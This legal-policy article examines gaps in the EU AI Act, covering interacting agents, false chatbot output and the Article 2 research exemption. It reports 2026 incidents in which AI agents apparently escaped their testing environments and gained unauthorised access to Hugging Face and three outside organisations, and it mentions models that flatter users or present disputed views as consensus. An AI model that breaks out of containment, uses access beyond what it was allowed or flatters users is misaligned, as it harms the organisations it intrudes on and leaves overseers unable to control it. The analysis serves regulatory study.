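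### Interacting agents were missing from the sources

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running programs, with little human direction. Suppose 1,000 job seekers each send 5 applications, spread evenly across 200 employers, so each employer receives 25. If the applicants then use agents to send 100 applications each, each employer receives 500. Employers respond with stricter automated screening, which gives applicants a reason to send even more. Good candidates may lose out even though every program works as its developer intended.

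The first version of the MIT repository had no subdomain for such risks. A 2025 update added one, according to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. By then, legislators had already adopted the AI Act. Even in the enlarged repository, only 5% of taxonomies mentioned these risks, so the omission began in the source papers.

The Act does address interaction in part, since Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. That would help if one agent's faulty message made another crash, but not in the hiring example, which involves no error. The employer's screening program would be high-risk, but the applicants' agents probably would not, and no provider would have to assess the combined effect.

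Zwetsloot and Dafoe came close to describing the problem in 2019, but they wrote about competition between people, companies and states. Drafters can find more material in newer taxonomies. IBM's, for instance, has a separate group for risks from agents, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

### Drafting reduced false output to accuracy

False output appears in the source papers. In the repository, 37% of taxonomies mention false or misleading information, and NIST's generative AI profile includes it as "confabulation". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as a malfunction, according to the Australian government's page on the report.

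The AI Act's duty of accuracy does not apply to most everyday chatbots, and hallucinations do not fit the definition of systemic risk well. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a broader duty for all foundation models, which could have covered the mass production of false statements because it included risks to democracy. Negotiators dropped this duty for ordinary models to limit burdens on smaller developers. There is no sign that they considered false output in particular, so the gap in coverage looks like a side effect of the compromise.

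Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that European rules and regulators understand hallucination too narrowly. Their classification includes flattery, oversimplification and a "consensus illusion", in which a model presents one view of a disputed question as if everyone agreed. Each sentence of such an answer may be true, so a test that compares sentences with known facts could pass it even if millions of people came away with the same distorted view.

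Li and colleagues also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people may trust a model more and check it less as it improves. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and its users check 70% of them. If every check works, 3 errors get through. A better model gets only 4 wrong, but its users check just 10%, so 3.6 errors get through. The paradox requires a steep fall in checking, since with a smaller fall the more accurate model would still be safer. Li and colleagues make their case mainly by conceptual argument.

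Accuracy also has advantages as a legal standard, because engineers can measure it and a court can decide whether a statement was false. A regulator that judged whether chatbots showed enough variety of opinion would come uncomfortably close to policing political speech.

Other laws deal with many individual cases. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. In Europe, data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so people can complain if a chatbot falsely says they committed crimes. These remedies depend on a victim who notices the error. They are much less useful if a model slightly misleads a million people about history or medicine and none of them has suffered enough to sue.

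### The research exemption was deliberate

Earlier writing on AI risk had also covered dangers that arise before release. Slattery and colleagues classified 13% of the risks in their database as arising before deployment, though many of these involve flawed training data. Anthropic's 2023 policy already included measures to prevent its models from escaping.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act nevertheless exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. HealthManagement's *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this work must still comply with other EU law, and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act separately exempts AI made solely for scientific research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exceptions often do not match how AI researchers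 work.

According to a recital, the exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. It also fits the product-safety law from which the Act took much of its structure. An unfinished toaster in a laboratory can hurt the people working on it but doesn't endanger the public until someone sells it, whereas an AI agent connected to the internet can cause damage elsewhere before its developer sells it.

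In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* noted that the OpenAI incident came days before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

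Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but its AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports this in its summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, did not publicly name the companies, but said the first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

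On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

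### Does the exemption protect the companies?

The companies' best argument is the text of Article 2. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers say this puts them outside the Act's scope. There is also a practical argument for a broad exemption. Developers have to test dangerous abilities to learn about them, and if an accident during a test can lead to a fine, they may run fewer tests or disclose fewer accidents.

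In reply, the Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

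Recital 97 gives the Commission some support. It says the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for minor internal processes that do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so Recital 97 does not settle the matter.

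Article 2 exempts activity before a model goes on the market, so much may depend on which models the companies were testing. The provider of a model already on sale would find it harder to rely on this exemption, even if the test was internal. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to show that Article 55 applied before the model went on sale.

An agent's unplanned exit from a test hardly fits the exception for real-world testing, though the exception might seem to help the Commission because the exit involved computers outside the laboratory. The Act describes such testing as a temporary trial that a provider sets up to collect data and check compliance. HealthManagement points out that the Act has no general definition of "real-world conditions". It is unclear, for example, how the rule applies to medical software that runs silently in a hospital.

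The Commission must also connect the incidents to systemic risks within the EU, which may be why it asked whether they affected any European organisations. Timing could cause another dispute, because the duties for these models had applied since August 2025 but at least one incident occurred before the Commission could impose fines. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties.

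Even if the exemption applies, the companies are still subject to the rest of the law. The organisations whose systems the agents entered may be able to claim compensation. Criminal law is harder to apply, because laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove if no employee chose the target or knew the agent had left the test.

California's 2025 law, by contrast, covers some risks that arise before release. It requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. But most break-ins of this sort would fall far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe.

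The Commission can change the compute threshold by itself, but it cannot rewrite Article 2. If the EU's courts decide that the exemption covers these tests, the European Parliament and the national governments would have to amend the Act before the AI Office could supervise a model at that stage.
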